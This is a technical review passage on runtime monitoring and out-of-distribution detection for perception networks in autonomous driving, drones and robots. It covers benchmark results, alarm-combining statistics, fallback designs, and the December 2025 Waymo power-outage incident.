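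Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) removed 1,203 such photographs when they built *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for nearly 40 detection methods. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as familiar images. Where a method had settings, they tuned them on unfamiliar classes that were not in the test, which removes the advantage ODIN had in its original experiments.

The benchmark divides unfamiliar images into near and far sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects, while the far sets show digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide unfamiliar images by content in this way, so the benchmark sorts ImageNet's unfamiliar sets by how well the monitors did on them. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of this sorting.

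The table gives the AUROC of seven post-hoc scores. ASH, the only one not described so far, sets most of a network's activations to zero and rescales the rest before computing the energy.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
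| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The ranking of scores on CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to choosing one for ImageNet. Nearest neighbours ranked first of the seven on CIFAR-10 but next to last on ImageNet's near sets, while ASH went from last to first. Rankings can change just as much with the choice of unfamiliar images. Angus and colleagues found that, with PSPNet, the dropout score, VarSum, was the worst on real scenes but close to the best on random noise.

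Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 helps to separate the effect of the number of classes from that of image size. The two datasets have the same image size and the same far sets, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance falls from 0.90 to 0.69 and that of maximum softmax probability from 0.91 to 0.78. The network's accuracy also falls, from 95% to 77%, which probably explains part of the drop. ImageNet images have about 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-100 images at the usual input size, yet all seven scores do better on ImageNet's far sets. Those sets contain different images from the CIFAR-100 far sets, so the comparison is loose, but larger images clearly don't always make detection harder.

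Near sets remain difficult. On ImageNet, the best score in the table improves on maximum softmax probability by 0.11 on far sets but only 0.02 on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far sets.

Special training methods also lose their advantage on large images. On CIFAR-10, the best of them beat the best post-hoc scores by about 0.02 AUROC on near sets and 0.03 on far ones, but on ImageNet the post-hoc scores did better. The highest near AUROC on ImageNet, 0.82, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a standard technique that trains the network on altered and blended copies of its images.

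More accurate networks did not reliably make better monitors, although Henriksson had linked higher accuracy to better detection on CIFAR-10. Two transformers, ViT and Swin, classified 81% to 82% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage in detection. ASH and ReAct, the best-performing detection scores on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, and *CORE* later found the same weakness. The relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on the transformers.

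In all these tests, only new classes count as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the familiar images included corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of ImageNet classes. The near AUROC of most methods fell by more than 0.10, and for maximum softmax probability it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The monitors often scored a blurred picture of a known object as high as a clear picture of an unknown one.

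Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a person wouldn't call a blurred dog something new. It is less clearly a failure for a runtime monitor. The network classified 76% of the ordinary familiar images correctly but only 54% of the enlarged set, so many of the apparent false alarms would have stopped wrong predictions.

Later work has made the near case harder. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet itself. Another team had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found no suitable class for 2,597 of them. Annotators re-examined these using image searches and descriptions from a language model. They kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a freshwater fish labelled "electric ray". Another 962 turned out to show an ImageNet class.

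The familiar and unfamiliar images come from the same collection, so differences in style or source give a monitor little help. Every combination of network and monitor missed at least 51% of the unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones. The best network trained or adapted with ImageNet labels was DINOv3, which had first learned from well over a billion unlabeled images, and it missed 64.4%. The strongest network on existing benchmarks had a miss rate 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO, the checked set from *In or Out?* that OpenOOD uses as a near set.

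The ranking changed again. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance that first scale every feature vector to the same length performed best with six of the eight networks, though sometimes by only two or three percentage points. The original version had been almost useless on ImageNet in 2023. The new test is unusually hard because people had once mistaken every image in it for a known class, and over half the images show a close relative of that class. An unknown object on a road will usually differ more from the known classes, but will also be much smaller in the image.

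### Unknown objects on the road

Road-anomaly benchmarks score monitors pixel by pixel on street scenes that contain unknown objects. In Fishyscapes, the Static part has objects pasted into Cityscapes images, and the Lost & Found part has real photographs of small obstacles such as crates. Angus and colleagues criticise the pasted objects for their wrong sizes and hard edges, which a monitor could use to detect them. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs. Its anomaly track has unknown objects anywhere in the scene, and its obstacle track has them on the road. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that the objects in the anomaly track were in the original photographs but fall outside the 19 Cityscapes classes.

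AUROC is a poor measure for this task because so few pixels are anomalous. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for maximum softmax probability on Static, but the method flags 23.3% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. Researchers therefore also report average precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all detection rates. Maximum softmax probability has an average precision of only 27% on Static.

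Newer methods do far better, as the next table shows. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compiled the results and also introduces a method of that name. PEBAL trains a network to abstain on outliers, RbA and UNO use the masks of newer segmentation networks, and PixOOD is another recent method. Each cell gives the average precision, then the share of ordinary pixels the method flags when it catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

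| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% / 40.8% | 5.0% / 12.7% | not listed |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9% / 11.6% | 91.8% / 0.5% | 70.8% / 6.3% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% / 2.0% | 93.2% / 0.2% | 74.8% / 2.7% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9% / 54.3% | 88.9% / 0.3% | 93.6% / 0.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% / 2.5% | 90.6% / 0.07% | 77.8% / 11.6% |

Results on the anomaly track have improved greatly since 2022, so methods can find unknown objects in large images. But no method in the table is best on every benchmark. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost & Found, yet it flags more than half of all ordinary pixels on the anomaly track. Mu and colleagues list MultiShiftSeg as having the highest average precision on the obstacle track, at 95.3%.

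Even 2% of the pixels in a Cityscapes frame is about 42,000 pixels. The benchmarks don't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm during an hour of ordinary driving.

Many of these methods are no longer simple add-ons to a finished network. LARAD, for example, first computes a map of maximum softmax scores, then passes it to an extra branch of the network trained on images with artificial anomalies.

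Training on outliers isn't always necessary. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8% on the anomaly track, while flagging 2.9% of ordinary pixels, without retraining the network or using outlier images. It filters suspicious regions by their position relative to the road. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also uses a model that links images and text, and improves average precision on anomaly-track images by 6.4 percentage points over the method it builds on.

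Small differences between such results mean little because papers sometimes report different scores for the same method on the same benchmark. For example, OoDDINO lists an average precision of 22.7% for the SML method on Lost & Found, while LARAD lists 36.6%. Different base networks or different parts of the benchmark could explain the gap.

Mu and colleagues also argue that most methods respond to unusual textures and ignore where an object is. A traffic cone is harmless beside the road but dangerous in a lane, and its texture is the same in both places. To teach this difference, they moved ordinary objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road and produced over 6,000 training images. They believe LARAD is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles because it relies on the layout of the scene, which would explain its weak result on Lost & Found.

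### Foundation models as input monitors

Another approach leaves the driving network unchanged and uses a much more broadly trained network as the monitor. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests four vision foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large and varied image collections. The four are CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO (an object detector that accepts text descriptions).

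The foundation model turns each camera image into a feature vector f of 512 to 1,536 numbers. To fit the monitor, the researchers computed these vectors for the Cityscapes training images and modelled their distribution in five ways. The cheapest compares f with the average training vector f̄:

s(x) = 1 − cos(f, f̄)

The most complex is a normalizing flow that models features f and uses −log p(f) as the anomaly score. Flows had failed badly on raw pixels, but these features mostly describe the content and style of a scene.

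The best combination was Grounding DINO with a flow. It was compared with seven existing scores on a DeepLabV3+ segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table shows the AUROC of this monitor and four of those scores for distinguishing ordinary Cityscapes images from those in four unfamiliar sets.

| Monitor | Lost and Found | Inserted objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
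| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| ODIN | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO with a flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Energy did no better than guessing, and only GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, had any strong results. The older scores were at some disadvantage because the segmentation network learned to label pixels, so one strange object may hardly affect a score for the whole image. Even so, an engineer could not assume that a score that works on CIFAR-10 would detect fog in complete street images.

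Broad pretraining seems to matter most for new objects. When the same type of network was trained only on ImageNet, the AUROC with a flow fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on Lost and Found but was still 0.99 on artificial rain. The density model also matters. On the inserted objects, Grounding DINO's AUROC was 0.61 with the simple comparison to the average vector and 0.99 with the flow.

What the monitor detected is less certain. On two further sets, Indian roads and the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, several combinations flagged every unfamiliar image. Those images differ from Cityscapes in place, camera and weather as well as in objects, so the monitor may have detected the change of dataset rather than the unfamiliar objects. Lost and Found is closer to Cityscapes, but the researchers did not compare its images with and without obstacles. The set with inserted objects gives the best control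 because its backgrounds come from Cityscapes. However, an image generator produced the objects and may have left traces that a foundation model can detect.

Milder changes were harder to detect. At the usual threshold, Grounding DINO with a flow missed none of the images with dense artificial fog but 36% of those with light fog. On real photographs, it missed 4% of snowy scenes and 35% of rainy ones. It detected nearly all the images with artificial rain, which included drops on the lens.

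Keser and colleagues then tested whether the monitor could improve predictions on Indian roads. They sorted the images by how closely they resembled Cityscapes, kept the most familiar ones, and measured the mean IoU of DeepLabV3+ with three different backbones, the parts that extract features:

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
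| 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

The mean IoU rose at every step, so the monitor's score carries information about errors, although the monitor has no access to the network it monitors. But the gain is small given how many images are rejected. With ResNet-50, rejecting three quarters of the images lowered the risk, 1 minus IoU, only from 56.4% to 50.6%. The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of the Cityscapes images, would reject almost all the Indian images and leave the car with almost no predictions to use.

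### Cityscapes networks on four driving datasets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested the same trade-off at pixel level and on more datasets. They took three segmentation networks already trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet, DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNet backbone, and DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone. They applied them without retraining to new Cityscapes images and to three other datasets:

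- KITTI-360 comes from Karlsruhe in Germany. The study used 61,280 of its images, in two parts.
- BDD100K supplied 3,281 images from the United States and 362 from Israel.
- A2D2, recorded by Audi in southern Germany, supplied 41,277 images.

The monitor computed the Mahalanobis distance on the network's output instead of its hidden features. Each pixel has an output vector of 19 values, one per class. The researchers fitted the distance separately for each class, on up to a million correctly labelled training pixels, and scored each pixel against the class that the network predicts for it. Because the scores come from the network's output, they can reflect its overconfidence.

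Henriksson and colleagues set an example safety requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage, where coverage is a share of the labelled pixels. They counted a dataset as in-distribution for a network if some threshold met both conditions. Each cell below gives the figures for PSPNet, DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet and DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, in that order.

| Test images | IoU without monitor | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
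|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 82.5 / 80.1 / 81.0% | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.88 | 99.2 / 98.2 / 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, training part | 74.4 / 71.7 / 76.1% | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.80 | 94.6 / 62.2 / 98.3% |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 72.8 / 70.9 / 74.7% | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.79 | 86.2 / 46.4 / 93.5% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9 / 47.6 / 57.5% | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1 / 42.0 / 57.3% | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.69 | 0.16 / 0.01 / 0.07% |
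| A2D2 | 59.4 / 52.8 / 68.8% | 0.64 / 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.01 / 42.7% |

The AUROC appears to measure how well the distance separates misclassified pixels from correct ones within a dataset, not how well it separates Cityscapes from the other datasets. It falls from about 0.88 to between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K, so the monitor is worse at finding errors where the network makes more of them.

Henriksson and colleagues state that the monitor can "drastically" reduce risk, even on unseen datasets. The KITTI results support this. With ResNet-101, the risk on the validation part fell from 25.3% to 15%, and the monitor had to reject only about 6.5% of the pixels. With the same network on A2D2, the risk fell from 31.2% to 15.24% at 50% coverage, which means the monitor rejected half the pixels. That is a large improvement, but it narrowly misses the requirement.

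The claim fails on BDD100K, where even the best network had a risk of 28.59% at 50% coverage, down from about 43%. To reduce the risk to 15%, the monitor could accept at most 0.61% of the pixels, equal in area to a patch of about 75 by 75 pixels in a 1280 × 720 image. Outside Cityscapes, the networks met the requirement in five of 15 cases, all five on KITTI.

For PSPNet, stricter (lower) thresholds raised the risk on several datasets, so engineers can't assume that lowering the threshold makes a system safer. Risk can rise when a monitor rejects a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones. Suppose a class has 80 correct pixels and 20 wrong ones, counting both false detections and misses, so its IoU is 80%. If the monitor rejects 40 correct pixels and only two wrong ones, the IoU on the rest is 40/58, or 69%, and the risk rises from 20% to 31%.

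The method of setting thresholds overstates the monitor's performance. For each image, Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds between the lowest and highest distance in that image, then averaged the risk and coverage at each step. If the distances run from 2 to 20 in one image and from 10 to 100 in another, the middle threshold is 11 in the first and 55 in the second. A fixed threshold of 11 would reject nearly everything in the second image. They acknowledge that their procedure isn't feasible in operation and describe the result as the monitor's best possible performance. They also used each dataset's labels to find where the risk reached 15%, but a car arriving in a new country wouldn't have those labels.

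Different labelling rules may have made the results look worse than they were. A2D2 splits some classes more finely than Cityscapes, for example by separating drivable cobblestones from normal streets. If a mismatch causes a correct prediction to be recorded as an error, a monitor that rightly accepts the prediction is counted as missing an error. Suppose half of all recorded errors come from such mismatches and have the same distribution of scores as correct pixels. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 on the real errors would then have a measured AUROC of (0.90 + 0.50)/2, or 0.70, which is about the level found on A2D2.

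The datasets also differ in location, cameras and labels. KITTI comes from the same country as Cityscapes and uses labelling rules based on those of Cityscapes, but its images are much wider. BDD100K has the same 19 classes, so differences between class lists can't explain its poor results, but it comes from other countries and some of its cameras don't face straight ahead. A2D2 shows German roads from forward-facing cameras but has different labels. With so few datasets, nobody can tell how much each difference contributes to each drop. Henriksson and colleagues suggest training on images from several datasets for a fairer comparison.

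The study measures errors only on the 19 known classes, so it doesn't test unknown objects. Coverage can also be misleading for small objects, because a monitor could reject every pixel of a distant pedestrian and still have coverage above 99%.

Henriksson also gives example requirements that are closer to what a car needs. One is an IoU of 95% for objects within 80 metres. Reaching that IoU cut coverage to 62% even on PSPNet's training images. Another is that in 99% of ten-frame sequences, each recorded over one second, the IoU may fall below 80% in no more than two frames. Cityscapes can't be used to check this because its labelled frames are too far apart in time.

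The failure on BDD100K is convincing because a monitor with one fixed threshold would probably have done no better than one with these generous thresholds. The generous thresholds make the success on KITTI more tentative, but that result still suggests that a simple score can remove many errors when the roads and labels are close to those used in training. Testing on Cityscapes alone would not have revealed this difference between KITTI and BDD100K. It would also have favoured PSPNet, which had the highest IoU on Cityscapes but fell behind DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 on every other dataset.

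## From an alarm to a safe response

A rejection stops the system from using a prediction, but it prevents an accident only if the system then does something safer in time. A car can't brake for every rejected frame, so the monitor usually combines results from several frames before raising an alarm, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

### Combining frames into an alarm

The simplest rule is a k-of-n vote, which raises an alarm when the monitor has rejected at least k of the last n frames. If the monitor rejects each familiar frame with probability a, and the frames are independent, the vote raises a false alarm with probability

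Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where j runs from k to n

With a = 5%, a 3-of-5 vote lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.12%. At 10 frames per second, the monitor rejects 1,800 familiar frames an hour, but the vote is in alarm for only about 42 frames.

The real improvement is smaller because errors in neighbouring frames share causes. A reflection that lasts two seconds produces 20 rejections in a row, and the vote filters out only the first two. If half of the false alarms have such lasting causes, the false-alarm rate can't fall much below 2.5%.

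Voting also changes how often the monitor catches an unknown object. Again assuming independent frames, voting raises the detection rate to 84% for a monitor that rejects the object in 70% of frames, but lowers it to 16% for a weak monitor that rejects it in only 30%.

Five frames at 10 Hz take half a second, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 40 metres to stop. The vote can pass after three frames if the monitor rejects all three, but if the monitor rejects only some of the frames showing an object, the vote may take all five frames or longer.

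A cumulative sum uses the size of each score as well as whether it crosses a threshold. If m is the score of a frame, the monitor keeps a running total

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + m_{t−1} − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit τ. The allowance δ is slightly higher than a normal score, so the total stays near 0 on an ordinary road. Take δ = 6 and τ = 156. One odd frame with a score of 50 lifts the total to 44, and ordinary frames with a score of 2 bring it back to 0 in 11 steps. A steady score of 20 adds 14 per frame and triggers an alarm after 12 frames. A steady score of 8 also triggers one eventually, after 79 frames.

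### The martingale test

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, took those values of δ and τ from one version of their own monitor. Its scores come from conformal p-values, which are low when few calibration images look as strange as the new one. For familiar, independent inputs, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. To test whether too many are low, the monitor computes a quantity called a martingale:

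M = ∫₀¹ Π ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

The product has one factor for each p-value, and the integral averages over all values of ε, so there is no need to choose one. The calculation resembles a series of bets that the next p-value will be low. With ε = 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, so three of them multiply it by 125, while a p-value of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. If the p-values are evenly spread, the factor averages 1, so the expected stake does not change.

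If the p-values are independent, M has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. P-values from camera frames are not independent, and Cai and Koutsoukos point out that M would keep growing over a long sequence even on familiar images. They built two monitors designed to avoid this problem.

The first monitor uses a variational autoencoder to draw several codes for each image and decode them, and it gets a p-value from each reconstruction. A cumulative sum then adds up log M from frame to frame. But all the reconstructions are of the same image, so they hardly count as separate evidence. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign badly, which pushed the score up until the car had passed the sign. The second monitor uses a network trained to map all familiar images close to one central point. It takes the distance from that point as its score and computes M over a short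 window of recent frames.

They tested both on a simulated emergency braking system. A car approached a stopped car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The training images showed at most light rain. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain grew heavier than that. In one such run, the network's error reached almost 11 metres, compared with an average of 0.56 metres in testing, and the cars collided.

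Depending on the settings, the monitors raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 ordinary runs and missed none of the 92 runs in which the rain passed the training limit. On average, the alarm came 12 to 21 frames after the rain passed that limit, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds at 20 frames per second. A car at 90 kilometres per hour travels 15 to 26 metres in that time. Cai and Koutsoukos ended each run at the alarm, so the experiment can't show whether the car would have stopped in time. They also searched for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and they don't mention using separate runs for that search.

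Computing time adds to the delay. The autoencoder monitor took 37 milliseconds per frame with 10 reconstructions. With 20, it took 75 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. The other monitor needed about 2 milliseconds.

In a second test, attackers painted lines on the road to mislead a self-driving network. The monitors detected all 105 attacks, but only 69 of the attacks caused a crash. The other 36 alarms correctly flagged the images, but a car that stopped for them would have stopped unnecessarily.

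### What the system can do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues expect developers to plan the response before deployment, including the immediate action and the fix for the underlying problem. Some options have much greater drawbacks than others.

Using another sensor or model is the least disruptive response to an alarm, because the journey continues. A second camera can replace one with a dirty lens, but fog affects both.

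Driving more cautiously takes a little more time. At 10 metres per second instead of 20, the stopping distance in the example above falls from 40 metres to 10, and a half-second delay uses up 5 metres instead of 10. Slowing down gives the monitor more time to confirm an alarm. A system could slow down after one or two rejections and brake hard only when more evidence has accumulated. This would make the many false alarms at a sensitive threshold easier to tolerate.

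Handing over to a person works only if that person is available and understands the scene. For a robotaxi, that person works remotely. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how a Waymo car that is unsure how to proceed contacts a remote team. A team member advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it, and the car then normally continues by itself. Until the advice arrives, the car has to keep itself and others safe.

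Stopping or landing ends the mission and is not automatically safe. A car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance, and a drone that shuts off its motors falls on whatever is below.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, also known as the Simplex pattern, builds the fallback into the system's design. A complex component controls the system in normal operation. A monitor checks it, and a switch transfers control to a simpler component when a check fails. Engineers can verify the simple component thoroughly, so they don't have to prove the complex one safe.

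The switch has to act while the simple component can still prevent harm. If a car travels at speed v, brakes at a rate b and loses a time d before braking starts, it must switch when the distance to an obstacle is no less than

v·d + v²/(2b)

For the car in the voting example, this is 50 metres. Switching later can cause a collision even if the braking controller works perfectly.

He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, applied the pattern to an aircraft that taxis along a runway in a flight simulator. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and doesn't return to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. This avoids alarms for brief errors, which the steering corrects anyway, but it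 makes the response slow. The paper proposes fallbacks ranging from dead reckoning, which estimates the position from past movement, to stopping the aircraft and calling a remote operator.

Dead reckoning can replace the camera only briefly, because its errors add up. Perception is often hard to replace. A simple controller can take over from a learned one because both use the same inputs, such as speed and distance to the obstacle, but those inputs are missing when the perception network fails. If the 50-metre rule above takes its distance from the suspect network, the switch is no more reliable than that network.

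Ferreira and colleagues argue that in uncontrolled settings only deep networks can find pedestrians in camera images. A laser scanner can measure distance without a neural network, but they consider it too crude to distinguish pedestrians, for whom the car must stop, from moving vehicles, for which it may only need to slow down slightly. A car that stopped for every object the laser detected would avoid most collisions but be of little use. Fallbacks for perception therefore tend to restrict what the vehicle does, because they can't replace the information the network provided.

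Looking further ahead helps the switch act in time but can cause more needless interventions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a monitor predicts whether the mission will remain feasible. One or two steps were too few to react in time. On fault-free drives, the false rejection rate was 1% with one step, 8% with four, 11% with six and 2% with eight. The drop at eight steps could be chance. The mission success rates are all consistent with multiples of one sixth, so each setting may have had only a few drives.

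### Predicting crashes in a simulator

To measure whether an alarm comes early enough, researchers need recordings that end in failure, which simulators can produce safely. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) had three driving networks steer a simulated car around three tracks at up to 30 miles per hour, first in sunshine and then in darkness, rain, snow and fog. Their monitor, SelfOracle, averages an autoencoder's reconstruction error over recent frames. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors on familiar images and set the threshold at the value that only 5% or 1% of those errors should exceed.

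They divided the drives into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 54 metres in four seconds, far more than it needs to stop. A false alarm was an alarm in a window that did not lead to the car crashing or leaving the road. The table shows the results with a variational autoencoder.

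| Intended false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Share of alarms that were right, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77% of failures predicted, but its results don't support that combination. At the setting that predicts 77% of failures, the false alarm rate is 4.6% per window, or about one false alarm per minute in perfect weather. The stricter setting misses nearly half of the failures, and it raises a false alarm roughly every 25 minutes in perfect weather and about once a minute in altered conditions.

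Prediction remained almost as good six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be partly because conditions on the tracks worsened smoothly, giving early signs of trouble. A sudden obstacle would give no such signs. Stocco and colleagues scored SelfOracle on recorded drives, without letting it intervene, and left the response to later work. Guerin and colleagues did let a monitor intervene, in simulations where it could stop the car for a pedestrian.

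### Choosing where a drone lands

The fallback can also need monitoring. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) studied a drone that has to come down over a city. By default, it stops its motors and opens a parachute on the spot. Their system instead uses a segmentation network to look for landing sites clear of roads, cars and buildings, and ranks the candidates. A monitor checks them in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. The parachute is the last resort.

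The network processes a shrunken image because the full one would take about a minute. The basic monitor runs the same network again on a full-resolution crop around the candidate site and rejects the site if any unsafe class appears there. A more cautious version also rejects a site if the network assigns any pixel there a probability above 25% for both a safe and an unsafe class. Another version adds ten passes with Monte Carlo dropout.

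Guerin and colleagues gave every site a hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for any site that contained a road, car or building. On 70 images of city streets, using the site the network chose lowered the average score by 0.50 compared with opening the parachute on the spot. The table shows how much further the monitors lowered it, including under two simulated camera problems.

| Images | Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Further reduction in hazard | Time per image |
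|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Basic | 82% | 10.5% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| Normal | More cautious | 90% | 18.7% | 0.122 | 2.5 s |
| Normal | Basic with dropout | 82% | 10.7% | 0.148 | 34.5 s |
| Shifted pixels | Basic | 70% | 14.1% | 0.134 | 2.3 s |
| Shifted pixels | More cautious | 81% | 25.4% | 0.053 | 3.1 s |
| Motion blur | Basic | 94% | 50.5% | 0.026 | 0.6 s |

On normal images, the cautious monitor caught more unsafe sites but made the final choice of site slightly worse because it also rejected more good ones. With motion blur, the basic monitor caught nearly every unsafe site, but it also rejected half of the safe ones and barely improved the final choice.

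Dropout improved the hazard score by 0.004 but needed more than 30 seconds of extra computation, and a failing drone may not have that much time. The score does not account for this delay. The study included no drone flights, and the size of the gains depends on how the researchers weighted the hazards.

### Lead times and false alarms in newer studies

Work from 2025 and 2026 measures timing more carefully. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups consecutive alarms into events and counts false events per minute of driving. With one false alarm every two minutes, its best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the episodes in which the planned path led to a collision, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The test compared plans with recorded traffic, so the car never reacted to an alarm. It also used only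 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

These monitors predict collisions directly, but unfamiliarity alone may be a much worse predictor of failure. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a novelty score based on front-camera features predicted a planner's failures no better than guessing (AUROC 0.500). A monitor trained on labelled failures and the planner's own internal features predicted them well. However, some high scores were weak evidence of a useful monitor. The driving command alone predicted wrong headings with an AUROC of 0.795, because these failures are rare on straight roads and common in turns.

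Robot arms allow more direct tests, because a failed grasp harms nobody. *RESCUE* (2026) examines whether acting on an alarm would have helped. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress had an AUROC of 0.979, but this fell to 0.637 after a correction for the length of each run. Failed runs last longer, so elapsed time alone can appear to predict failure. The alarms also came too late for stopping to save much time. Another monitor ranked failures well, but its false alarm rate was 26.5% at a threshold meant to give 5%.

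*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. On one set of simulated tasks, it raised the alarm in 48% of failing runs before the fastest successful run would have finished, compared with 39% for a version that stopped learning. An alarm that early may still come after the failure has become irreversible. The monitor raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful runs, but in 19% to 37% when several conditions changed together, which is the kind of change that makes a monitor necessary.

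### When the fallback blocks the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. According to a filing by Waymo (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission, these requests began to rise far above their usual number at about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars waiting at dark junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

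Most crossings went well. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing also lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and in over 96% of them the car resumed driving by itself. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials said at a city hearing in March 2026 that people had to move more than 60 cars manually.

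During San Francisco's power outages, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026). Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which remote workers released them mattered.

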